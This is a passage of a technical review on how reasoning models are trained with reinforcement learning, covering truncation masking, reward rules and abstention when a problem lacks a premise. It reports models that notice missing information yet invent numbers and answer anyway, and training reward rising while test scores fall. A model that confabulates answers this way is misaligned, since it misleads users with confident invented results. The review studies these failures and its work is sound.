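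Verma's run in *What Broke & Why* stalled under masking. Verma recommends masking when truncation is abnormal, but not when ordinary reasoning regularly reaches the limit.

### Rewards and test scores in Open-R1

Open-R1, Hugging Face's public attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, is kalomaze's cautionary example. The project's log, by lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, covers a series of runs in April 2025 that trained Qwen2.5-7B on Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset.

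Without masking, response length exploded midway through training. The team suspected truncated traces, but it also found that training was steadier when it removed the KL penalty or regularly updated the penalty's reference model. Masking then made runs mostly stable even with four updates per batch, which had been unstable before. Masking didn't fix every problem, however. One response to a puzzle about dwarves and teacups starts with ordinary reasoning and then turns into an endless string of unrelated words joined by hyphens, which a check for exact repetition would probably miss.

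By 11 April, lewtun considered overlong filtering essential for stability. But in a run with the filter on, over about 20,000 problems, scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose at first and then fell while the training reward kept rising.

kalomaze suspects the mask, for the reason given in the argument above. If masking removes the signal from hard problems, the model can earn more reward on the rest while getting worse at difficult tests. The post admits that there are too many confounding variables to prove this.

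The team's follow-up suggests that something other than masking caused the decline. The team suspected that the training problems were too easy or too unlike the tests. When it removed the easier problems from Big-Math, test scores improved and the decline became milder. The harder sets also produced longer responses, so if the mask stayed on, it would have had more to remove. If masking had caused the decline, harder problems should have made it worse. With the DAPO dataset, training reward and test scores rose together.

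The team later gave a different explanation, which kalomaze quotes. They said the decline went away when they raised the number of problems per batch from 32 to 128. kalomaze doubts this because the charts show no steady improvement with batch size. In one set of runs, training collapsed at a batch size of 64 but not at 128. In the other, it held up at 64 but seemed to be starting to decline at 128.

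The gap between reward and test scores also appears in runs that didn't use a mask. *DAPO*, which ran most of its experiments without filtering, reports that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy and attributes this to overfitting. The Phi-4 team, which scored truncated traces instead of masking them, found only a weak correlation between reward and AIME scores. The Open-R1 episode is better evidence that masking can steady an unstable run than that it harms test scores, and even the evidence for steadying comes from a few runs with different settings.

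### Published scoring rules

Published recipes differ on whether a truncated trace should score better or worse than a short wrong answer. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, follows DAPO in applying a soft penalty as a trace nears the length limit. *FrogNano* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, which edits files over many turns. An agent can fix a bug before it runs out of tokens, turns or time, so a truncated trace may already have solved the task. If it has, it gets half the full reward. The recipe turns off both the soft penalty and the mask from DAPO.

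| Recipe | Score for a truncated trace | Compared with a short wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | 0 | Same |
| Skywork | 0 | Same |
| *DAPO*, with soft penalty | −2 | Lower (−1 for wrong) |
| *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* | −1 | Lower (0 for wrong) |
| *Magistral* | Loses points through the length penalty | Lower |
| *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | −0.5 | Higher (close to −1 for wrong) |
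| *FrogNano* | 0.5 if the task is solved | Higher if the task is solved |
| lewtun, later Open-R1 runs | Left out of the update | No direct comparison |

The distinction between truncated and unanswered responses also matters in mathematics. *CreditFilter* (2026), which tests a method for weighting tokens in the update, reports how often models reached the token limit on MATH-500 after already boxing an answer. The starting model did this in 3.8% to 5.0% of responses. After 400 steps, the rate was 7.5% to 11.6% for models trained with DAPO and 0.3% or less for models trained with plain GRPO. With the paper's own method, it was 3.3% to 3.6%.

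A reported truncation rate can therefore include many traces whose reasoning was complete. A verifier that accepts a boxed answer anywhere in the trace might give such a trace full reward, while the Phi-4 rule gives it −0.5 even if the answer is right.

### Longer failures in Phi-4-reasoning-plus

The Phi-4 reward deliberately gives longer failures a higher score. Its designers wanted concise correct answers, but they also wanted the model to think more when it was wrong. A wrong answer with a length of L tokens gets

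$$R = -0.5 - 0.25\,\big(1 + \cos(\pi\rho)\big), \qquad \rho = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{L}{3{,}702}\Big)$$

The reward for a wrong answer is close to −1 for a very short response and rises to −0.5 at 3,702 tokens, where it stays. A trace that reaches the limit of 31,744 tokens without an end-of-sequence token also gets −0.5. Correct answers get 1 up to 25,600 tokens, after which the reward falls, reaching 0.5 at the limit.

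An abstention after 500 tokens would score about −0.98, lower than using the whole budget without answering. Suppose a group of eight has three correct traces, one wrong after 5,000 tokens, one abstaining after 500, and three truncated. Ignoring a small separate penalty for repetition, the advantages are +1.27 for the correct traces, −0.64 for the wrong and truncated ones, and −1.25 for the abstention. The loss also divides by length, so it pushes down each token of the abstention about 120 times as strongly as each token of a truncated trace.

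Unlike a binary reward, this reward also has an effect when every trace fails. If seven traces run out of tokens and one stops after 500 tokens to say that a premise is missing, the abstention gets an advantage of −2.65 and each truncated trace gets +0.38. The update makes the model more likely to work until the budget runs out. The repetition penalty has an eighth of the weight of the accuracy reward, so it would usually be too small to reverse this. Of the published rules in the table, only this one would directly teach a model to keep working on a problem it can't solve.

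Phi-4's training curves are consistent with that incentive. Wrong answers lengthened faster than correct ones, which the team attributes to its reward design. The share of truncated traces rose, and the reward levelled off. In rStar2-Agent, where all failures scored the same, the truncation rate came back down after each spike. But the two runs also differ in their starting models, budgets and use of tools, and dividing the loss by length would favour long failures in Phi-4 even without the special reward.

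The model still improved on the tests its developers cared about, with its AIME 2025 score rising from 63.1% to 78.0% after 90 steps of reinforcement learning. The team didn't measure whether the model became less willing to abstain.

### Removing problems without a checkable answer

Developers also influence abstention through the problems they leave out or rewrite because the answers are hard to check.

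The integer answers in *DAPO* can be checked reliably, but rewording the problems to produce them also reveals that an answer exists and what form it takes. For example, the circle problem gives the form of its answer, and a problem about the volume of a tetrahedron states that the answer is a fraction k/m and asks for k + m. Training on such problems gives a model little incentive to check whether the conditions are sufficient.

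Shang and colleagues also required integer answers. They started with over 100,000 candidate problems, including the 17,000 DAPO problems and 93,000 from an online mathematics forum, and ended with 42,000. They removed "The limit does not exist" as an unverifiable answer, although it is the complete and correct answer to some calculus problems. Examples with that answer were the closest the dataset came to rewarding a model for saying that a question has no numerical answer, and after the cleaning such a response never earns a reward.

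Another of their filters catches only some faulty problems. A second model, Qwen3-32B, attempted each forum problem 16 times, and the team kept the problem only if at least two attempts matched the recorded answer. Suppose the problem about James's sprints had lost the length of a sprint but kept its answer of 540 metres. If Qwen3-32B assumed 60 metres in one attempt out of ten, the problem would have about a 49% chance of passing. If it did so in one attempt out of fifty, the chance would be about 4%. So the filter removes most problems whose missing value is hard to guess, but it keeps many where the value is easy to guess, and training on those rewards guessing.

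Open-R1 had the opposite problem. Its reward function originally gave 1 whenever the software couldn't interpret the reference answer, even one as simple as "6" without the expected formatting. A question with such an answer would then provide no training signal. The team fixed the bug and planned to filter out answers that the software couldn't interpret or check.

These choices spread because teams reuse each other's data. *PAEC* trained all the methods it compared on the DAPO problems, and Open-R1 also moved to them. Teams can verify answers with a language model instead of exact matching. The Phi-4 team did this when it couldn't find a boxed answer, and such a verifier could in principle accept a sentence like "The limit does not exist".

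None of these teams trained the same model with and without the removed problems, so their reports can't be used to measure how much removing them affects abstention. The reports do show that a model can be trained for hundreds of reinforcement learning steps on only problems with numerical answers.

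## How reasoning models behave when a problem lacks a premise

Training reports mostly give accuracy on problems that have answers. Several groups have tested trained reasoning models on questions that lack a necessary premise, measuring how long the responses were and how often they mentioned that it was missing.

### Four sets of incomplete questions

Fan and colleagues ran the first detailed study, in April 2025. In symbols, their condition for a missing-premise problem is

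$$|F(P,Q)| = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad |F(P',Q)| \neq 1$$

Here F(P, Q) is the set of answers to the question Q that follow logically from the premises P, and P′ is P with one premise removed. Removing a premise can't make a new answer follow, so the second part means that no answer follows any more.

The team used three methods to build four datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
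| MiP-Formula | 50 | A program writes formulas with undefined variables | What is the value of ln(a + b)? |
| MiP-SVAMP | 300 | The question from one school problem replaces the question in another | Paco eats some of his cookies. How many pencils does she have? |
| MiP-GSM8K | 582 | One number disappears from a school word problem | James's sprints, without their length |
| MiP-MATH | 58 | The researchers take one necessary condition out of a competition problem | How many students take physics, given overlapping class numbers with one condition missing? |

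The first two sets fit the definition only loosely, since neither method starts with an answerable problem and removes a premise. They also lack intact versions for comparison. The other two pair every altered question with its original, so researchers can measure how a missing premise changes response length.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without special reasoning training, graded each response by judging whether its last two paragraphs contained an answer or a statement that the question lacked information.

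### Longer responses and fewer abstentions

These are the results for ten of the twelve models on the school word problems in MiP-GSM8K. The first three models had no special reasoning training.

| Model | Tokens, intact | Tokens, premise missing | Ratio | Abstained when premise missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
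| Gemma-2-27B | 148 | 131 | 0.9 | 53.8 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7 |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 1.7 | 40.0 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5 |
| s1.1-32B | 1,679 | 5,024 | 3.0 | 16.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,896 | 4,780 | 2.5 | 10.1 |

Two of these figures are uncertain. The paper's main table gives s1.1 and QwQ identical lengths on intact problems, both here and on the competition set, which looks like a copying error. The 1,679 tokens for s1.1 come instead from a chart in the same paper, which also puts the distilled DeepSeek model's abstention rate at 33.7%, not 24.6%. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern.

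DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than two and a half times as much when a premise was missing, yet abstained on only about one question in six. GPT-4o wrote about the same amount either way and abstained on nearly half, which is still a poor result because none of these questions has an answer. Ma, Dai and colleagues likewise found in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* that language models often treat faulty problems as well posed, or overthink them and repeatedly correct themselves.

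OpenAI's o1 is an exception to the low abstention rates of the reasoning models. It abstained more often than any other model on this set, and on the undefined formulas it abstained 78% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. But it still wrote 2.4 times as much when a premise was missing, which shows that a model can reason at length and still decline to answer. OpenAI's o3-mini abstained less than half as often as o1. OpenAI has not published how it scored abstentions in training, so it is unclear why o1 abstained more often.

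How often DeepSeek-R1 abstained depended heavily on the kind of missing premise. When the question had nothing to do with the story, it abstained 84.3% of the time, though it used 1,996 tokens on average, compared with GPT-4o's 122. On the undefined formulas it abstained only 6% of the time, and QwQ never did, despite writing 7,937 tokens on average.

All the models did poorly on the competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 3.8% of them and QwQ on 1.9%, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which had no special reasoning training, also abstained on only 15.4% and 5.8%. Gemma did best at 38.5%, but it also abstained on 11.5% of the intact versions, so some of its correct abstentions were probably indiscriminate. These percentages are rough because the set is small. They are all multiples of 1/52, so they seem to cover 52 questions rather than the stated 58.

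### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

In one altered problem, Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50 and the task is to find the original price, but the size of the discount is missing. GPT-4o replied that it needed the discount and offered to calculate the price once it was provided. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the problem gave no percentage and might be incomplete. It then discussed making an assumption and eventually gave a price based on one.

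Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check each paragraph of the reasoning for doubts about whether the question could be answered. On the altered school problems, DeepSeek-R1 expressed such a doubt in 95.5% of its responses, on average first doing so around the second paragraph. QwQ expressed one in 99.6% of its responses but abstained in only 10.1%. The researchers conclude that the models can tell that a premise is missing but don't "dare" to abstain.

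The 95.5% may overstate how often the model noticed the missing premise. The grader checked whether a paragraph contained a suspicion "that the answer depends on some other unspecified condition", which could include a passing remark. The researchers found the grader's judgements unstable and ran each check three times. The published rates also cover only altered questions, so it isn't clear how often the same check would flag an unaltered one.

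After first expressing doubt, models mostly express more doubt. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response when a premise was missing, compared with about four times on intact problems. The number of paragraphs rose only from 21 to 54, so these words became about four times as frequent per paragraph. Among s1.1's responses of more than 50 paragraphs, the paragraphs resembled one another slightly more when a premise was missing, with an average similarity of 0.50 compared with 0.45. Responses that long are unusual for s1.1 on intact problems.

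Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured noticing and abstaining separately. Their detection rate is the share of responses whose reasoning explicitly recognises that information is missing or ambiguous. Abstention at detection is the share of those responses that go on to abstain:

$$\text{A@D} = \frac{\text{responses that detect the gap and abstain}}{\text{responses that detect the gap}}$$

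They tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a newer reasoning model from Alibaba. The questions came from Fan's datasets and from history, mathematics, science and medical diagnosis. Both models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had recognised a gap. Five people checked 200 abstentions and found that every one had recognised the missing information first, so the responses can be divided into three groups:

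| Response to an incomplete question | DeepSeek distilled, 14B (%) | Qwen3 Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the gap and abstained | 18.6 | 21.1 |
| Recognised the gap and answered anyway | 26.7 | 31.8 |
| Did not recognise the gap | 54.7 | 47.1 |

By this measure, failing to notice the gap is the larger problem, accounting for about two thirds of the DeepSeek model's failures and three fifths of Qwen3's. In Fan's study, however, the larger 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt in 83.3% of its responses. The studies may differ because Gu's team required explicit recognition or because its questions covered more subjects. The difference matters for the scoring hypothesis because a reward that treats abstaining as failure could readily explain why a model answers after noticing a gap, but less easily why it fails to notice one.

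Qwen3 abstained on only 21.1% of incomplete questions, though it averaged just 7% more tokens on them than on complete ones (2,839 versus 2,659). For the DeepSeek model, the difference in length was 54%. These averages pool several datasets, so they aren't a paired comparison like Fan's, but they suggest that a model can avoid overthinking incomplete questions and still answer most of them instead of abstaining.

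When Gu and colleagues told the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information, abstention on incomplete questions rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 65.8% for Qwen3. Both then abstained in more than 90% of the cases where they recognised a gap. Accuracy on complete questions fell by about three percentage points. Responses also became much shorter, but Gu and colleagues had used the same instruction to ask for as few tokens as possible when the question was answerable. Much of the failure to abstain is therefore default behaviour that a user can override, though even with the instruction both models answered at least a third of the incomplete questions.

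In a wider comparison by the same team, open and closed models abstained on 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions, despite high accuracy on solvable ones. The paper describes them as frontier models, but the lowest figure matches that of the 14B DeepSeek model, which came out in January 2025. The comparison dates from May, so it predates the strongest models of late 2026, whose abstention rates could be quite different.

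### People and models on similar questions

In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning models with people on questions from two benchmarks. QuestBench contains school arithmetic problems with one variable missing. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues published in 2025, combines 20 datasets covering many reasons not to answer, so a good score takes more than spotting a missing premise. The reasons include missing context, false premises, out-of-date information and questions that nobody can answer.

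The researchers recruited 126 people online and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. After seeing examples of both types, participants labelled each of six questions "answerable" or "not definitively answerable", then typed either an answer or an explanation of what was missing.

Human participants identified unanswerable questions at a rate above chance, though they were better at recognising answerable ones. They took about the same time on both. The estimated difference was 3%, with a 95% interval from about 13% less time on answerable questions to 21% more. On the arithmetic problems, they seemed to spend slightly longer when there was an answer to work out. The study used only 24 questions and the times include typing, so it can't rule out modest differences. But participants showed no sign of spending several times as long on a question because a number was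 missing.

The models' prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible if it was. All the reasoning models, which had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and were worse than people at recognising when to abstain.

The evidence that the models also wrote more on unanswerable questions is weaker. Across the models, the researchers put the probability of a real difference at 85%. The four models they examined more closely averaged 1,261 tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions, about 20% more than the 1,055 on answerable ones. That is far less than the two- to fourfold increases common in Fan's study, perhaps because of the instruction to stop early.

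The models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, so at least three quarters of it may have been redundant. This agrees with Fan's finding that doubts appear early. However, a prompt that warns about missing information probably makes a model look for it sooner, so the figure may not apply to questions from users who don't know that anything is missing.

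People who answered unanswerable questions often made assumptions too. For example, a person asked who the prime minister is may name the prime minister of their own country. The models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as the typical number of students on a campus, and calculate with it. An invented number can be harder for a user to catch because correct arithmetic follows it.

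### Unfinished responses and conditional answers

Evaluations have token limits too. When the limit cuts off a response, a grader looking for an abstention will usually record a failure to abstain, even if the abstention would have come in the next paragraph. Truncation also makes measured response lengths too low.

A tight token limit can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary arithmetic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with 1,024. The share of truncated responses fell from 59.2% to 0.2%. In a separate run with reasoning on and a limit of 256, every response ran out of tokens during the reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%. A tight limit on an abstention test would put reasoning models at a similar disadvantage.

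Fan's grading had no category for unfinished responses. On the formulas and swapped questions, GPT-4o could grade a response only as saying that the conditions were insufficient or as giving a number or formula. On the other sets it could also grade a response as a wrong answer, which is presumably how it would grade most unfinished ones. The paper's description of its generation settings doesn't give a maximum length, but the 32B distilled model averaged 12,911 tokens on the formulas, so some of its responses may well have hit a limit.

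Truncation can't explain most of the failures in Tsvilodub's study. The study limited responses to 10,000 tokens. If that limit applied to the four models that averaged 1,261 tokens, at most about one in eight of their responses could have reached it, because a larger share would have raised the average.

Reporting unfinished responses separately avoids the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) accompanies every accuracy figure with the share of responses that contained a usable answer. An abstention study could likewise report the truncation rate next to the abstention rate.

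Graders also differ on what counts as a good response. If James runs nine sprints a week and the length of a sprint is missing, "nine times the length of one sprint" is correct and useful. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) accepts such conditional answers, as well as asking for the missing premise or declining to answer. For the formula set, Fan instructs the grader to count any formula with variables as an answer. A model that says the value of ln(a + b) is ln(a + b) is therefore scored as failing to abstain. The very low abstention rates on that set may count some sensible responses as failures, although QwQ's average of nearly 8,000 tokens suggests that it was not responding this way.

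### What might cause the habit

These studies test models after training, so their results reflect many earlier decisions about data, rewards and algorithms. Tsvilodub and colleagues came closest to isolating a cause by comparing reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families. The reasoning models had a larger gap between answering and abstaining, and only they showed signs of writing more on unanswerable questions. The researchers attribute both differences to reasoning training.

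That conclusion is plausible, but "reasoning training" can combine imitation of long solutions, reinforcement learning and a change in the mix of problems. The gap can also widen because reasoning training improves accuracy on answerable questions. In one of the pairs, different companies had post-trained the two models. Fan's results include a smaller version of the same comparison, with four models built on the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B. The instruction-tuned version abstained on 44.0% of the altered school problems, while the three reasoning models abstained on 10.1% to 24.6%. Pretraining and model size therefore can't explain the difference, but any part of the later training could.

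Truncated and abstaining traces both score as wrong, which favours guessing over abstaining. This fits the invented answers in Fan's examples, such as DeepSeek-R1 answering 2 after thousands of tokens on the question "What is the value of a?" These responses finished, so they don't show that a model has learned to keep working until the token limit. The paper also doesn't compare models trained with different scoring rules, so the invented answers could have other causes.

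A model trained only on complete problems may treat an apparent gap as its own mistake and keep looking for the intended reading. Gu and colleagues point out that training objectives for reasoning models often assume that a valid solution exists, and some developers remove problems without checkable answers. For example, in one response to a question asking for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, s1.1 tried interpretations from physics, programming and chemistry over more than 67 paragraphs, suggested that the question might come from a competition or puzzle, and settled on 63 by reading the letters as Greek numerals. Pretraining on textbooks could also teach a model to expect an answer, because textbook exercises nearly always have one.

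Because the loss divides by response length, it penalises long failures lightly. This would explain long responses better than the failure to abstain at the end of them. Such a loss doesn't make long responses inevitable, however. Gu and colleagues used one when they trained models with a reward for abstaining, and responses to incomplete questions became shorter.

**Models imitate long traces.** Two of the models with low abstention rates, s1.1 and the distilled DeepSeek model, learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on other models' solutions. They had no reinforcement learning stage of their own in which a truncated trace could score zero. s1.1 is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. It abstained on 16.0% of the altered school problems, compared with 44.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself.

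Fan and colleagues tested imitation directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas, then testing it on school word problems. The fine-tuned model wrote longer responses to both intact and altered problems, began writing more on the altered problems than on the intact ones, and abstained less often. The habit can therefore spread through very little training data, and from meaningless formulas to word problems.

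The experiment shows less clearly what the model learned. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 6% of the formulas, so roughly 47 of the 50 examples presumably showed it answering a question that had no answer. Training on those examples is close to directly teaching a model not to abstain. The experiment didn't include a second model trained on 50 responses to ordinary problems, which would have shown whether long reasoning alone has the same effect. It also doesn't explain how DeepSeek-R1 acquired the habit. Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning placed too few constraints on length, but they didn't test this. Scoring truncated traces as wrong is a constraint on length, so their explanation differs from the idea that this scoring causes the problem.

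Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, often without writing it down, and tends to reflect excessively if its reasoning then leads elsewhere. A missing premise could trigger this, because the model may guess a typical answer that no valid calculation can confirm. This would explain why reasoning runs long on a particular question, and it could operate alongside any of the causes in training.

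Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B can each run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, which allows a cleaner comparison of the two modes. Althoubi found that on every benchmark and at both sizes, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On a set of 500 competition problems, the probability of a match for the 8B model was 51% with reasoning and 38% without.

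Althoubi didn't test questions with missing premises. If the result carries over to them, a model asked several times about James's sprints may invent the same length each time, and the agreement would make the answer look reliable. Because both modes use the same weights, running Fan's questions in both would show how much of the failure to abstain comes from writing out the reasoning, but not which part of training caused the failure.

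## Training experiments that reward saying there is no answer

Several groups have changed the reward for abstaining or added unanswerable problems to the training data, then measured how often the trained model abstains.

### Training on solvable problems alone

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning selects against abstaining on all training problems unless abstaining is rewarded. This is slightly too strong for GRPO, because when a group has no correct trace, every trace gets the same score and abstaining isn't selected against. As evidence, the paper cites AbstentionBench, where reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average across two pairs of models, although the models in such pairs can also differ in other parts of their training.

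In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) compared four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. They trained the models using PPO with a binary correctness reward on about 40,000 competition problems that all had answers. In each prompt, they told the model to write "I don't know" in a box if it didn't know the answer.

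Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems in one set before training and 8% afterwards. The paper's main result, a drop of more than 80%, is relative to starting rates that were already low, averaging between 0 and 20%. The measure is also strict, since a response counts as a refusal only if the box contains that exact phrase. A model that explained what was missing but left the box empty would count as failing to refuse.

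This training included no unanswerable problems, so the models must have carried the habit over from solvable ones. The length effect that Fatemi and colleagues derived for PPO can't be the cause, because it requires λ below 1 and a negative reward for failure, and Shi and colleagues set λ to 1 and scored failures 0.

They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones from SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), a dataset they made by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter the competition problems. It could delete a condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question itself. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table gives percentages after training without and with the SUM problems:

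| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused SUM test problems | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

In the three larger models, the SUM problems more than undid the damage, raising refusal rates far above where they had started. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse until SUM problems made up 30% of its data. It still lost ten points on AMC 2023, a school competition with 40 problems, so refusals probably don't explain that loss.

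The refusals also extended to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 99% of a set of unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located. However, the tests included no answerable factual questions, so the model may have been refusing factual questions whether or not they had answers.

### The same questions with a different reward

Wei and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the score for abstaining. They trained the same models on factual questions with either the usual binary reward or TruthRL's three-valued reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

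The paper reports the shares of correct and wrong answers, and the remainder are abstentions. These are averages over four benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Abstained before training | Abstained, binary | Abstained, three-valued | Correct, binary | Correct, three-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 36.7 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents | 8.2 | 0.1 | 36.8 | 52.2 | 44.4 |
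| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 0.8 | 68.5 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with retrieved documents | 14.9 | 2.0 | 47.8 | 47.9 | 37.6 |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention, and the three-valued reward raised it well above its starting level. This is good evidence that scoring abstentions as wrong makes a model stop abstaining. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower with the three-valued reward than with the binary one, but for every correct answer lost, the model gave three to eight fewer wrong ones. These are factual questions that a model may not know the answer to, so the result may not carry over fully to long mathematical reasoning.

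### Where the reward sets the threshold

If an attempt succeeds with probability g, the three-valued reward gives it an expected score of

$$g\cdot 1 + (1-g)\cdot(-1) = 2g-1$$

An abstention scores 0, so it is the better choice when g, the chance of success, is below 50%. If an abstention scores s instead, the threshold is (1 + s)/2, which is 80% when s is 0.6 and 20% when s is −0.6. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes s adjustable in its version of TruthRL. That version gives −1 to any response that is neither a valid correct answer nor a valid abstention, including a truncated trace with no answer.

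With a token budget, g is the probability that the trace both finishes and is right. In the earlier circle example, a trace near the limit had a 20% chance of finishing and, if it finished, a 70% chance of being right. An immediate guess had a 20% chance of being right. Guessing was the best option under a binary reward. Under the three-valued reward, abstaining is best, with an expected score of 0, compared with −0.60 for guessing and −0.72 for continuing.

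If a developer instead gave truncated traces a score of 0, continuing would score 0.2 × (2 × 0.7 − 1), or +0.08, on average, which is more than abstaining would score. On a missing-premise problem, running out of tokens would score the same as saying what is missing. So a three-valued reward discourages endless working only if truncated traces score below abstentions.

Under GRPO, the 50% threshold applies to the group, so an abstention scores above the group average whenever failures outnumber correct traces. In a group with three correct traces, one wrong, one abstaining and three truncated, each correct trace gets an advantage of +1.21, the abstention +0.13 and each of the four failures −0.94. Under the binary reward, the same abstention gets −0.77. Abstention is penalized only when correct traces outnumber failures, although Wei and colleagues describe it as penalized in groups with at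 least one correct trace.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to make the abstention score depend on the question's difficulty. They estimate difficulty from p̂, the share of non-abstaining attempts in the group that were correct. Answering is worth 2p̂ − 1 on average, so they value abstaining at the negative of that, 1 − 2p̂.

Using that value directly as a reward would have a side effect. In a group with one correct trace, five wrong and two abstaining, it would raise each abstention's reward from 0 to 0.67. This also raises the group average and cuts the correct trace's advantage from +2.12 to +1.54. TIAR avoids this by computing the ordinary advantages first and then adjusting only the abstentions:

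$$A_{\text{abstain}}' = A_{\text{abstain}} + \lambda(1-2\hat p)$$

When λ is 1, the abstentions in this group go from +0.71 to +1.37. If five traces were correct and one wrong, the abstentions would go from −0.71 to −1.37.

Pan and colleagues criticize the ordinary three-valued reward for its fixed threshold of 50%, but their adjustment is zero at p̂ = 0.5, so it doesn't move the threshold. It only strengthens the incentives on either side, by an amount set by λ. Their paper also describes a scheme by Jiayun Wu and colleagues that does move the threshold. A user chooses a risk level t, and an abstention scores 2t − 1, so abstaining is better whenever the chance of success is below t.

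The measured benefit of TIAR is small. It beat the ordinary three-valued reward on 17 of 31 test sets, with one training run each. On word problems with missing information, its score for abstaining on the right questions was slightly higher with Qwen3-8B and slightly lower with Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's averages are also inconsistent. The ordinary reward averages 72.45 in one comparison, but in another that also includes the ordinary reward, the paper calls TIAR the best setting with an average of 71.9.

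The UCPO method also computes a separate advantage for abstentions. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, it sets all advantages in a group to zero unless the group contains both correct and incorrect answers. No answer to a missing-premise problem can be correct, so UCPO would not reward a model for noticing the missing premise unless the dataset wrongly kept an answer.

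### Rewarding abstention when a premise is missing

The three-valued reward scores an abstention 0 whether the problem is faulty or just too hard. Gu and colleagues distinguish these cases by training on Fan's missing-premise problems together with solvable ones. An abstention scores 1 if a premise is missing and −1 if the problem is solvable. A correct answer scores 1, and any other answer scores 0.

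GRPO with this reward, which they call plain reinforcement learning, raised abstention on incomplete questions from 21.1% to 63.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and from 18.6% to 52.7% for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model. Both models still answered at least 99% of the complete questions. But telling the models to check for missing information, without this training, had worked about as well.

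Training mainly reduced how often the model identified missing information but answered anyway. According to the paper's main table, the trained Qwen model identified the missing information in 69.4% of its responses and abstained in 91.7% of those. It therefore identified the gap but still answered on about 6% of the questions, down from 32% before training. In most of its remaining failures, it did not identify the gap.

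Their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model begins its reasoning with a short block in which it lists the given information, checks whether it is sufficient and concludes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it concludes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning at once and abstain.

The team first fine-tuned the models on 1,091 examples of this format, then trained them with GRPO and a reward made of four terms:

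$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{length}}$$

The format term is 1 if the response follows the required structure. The consistency term is 1 if the model abstains after its own verdict of "UNANSWERABLE" or gives an answer after "ANSWERABLE". The task term is the reward from plain reinforcement learning, and it applies only when the other two terms are 1.

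The length term applies only to failures and ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. If a premise is missing and the model doesn't abstain, shorter responses score higher. If the problem is solvable and the model doesn't solve it, longer ones do. Leaving that term out, the totals are:

| Response | Format | Consistency | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
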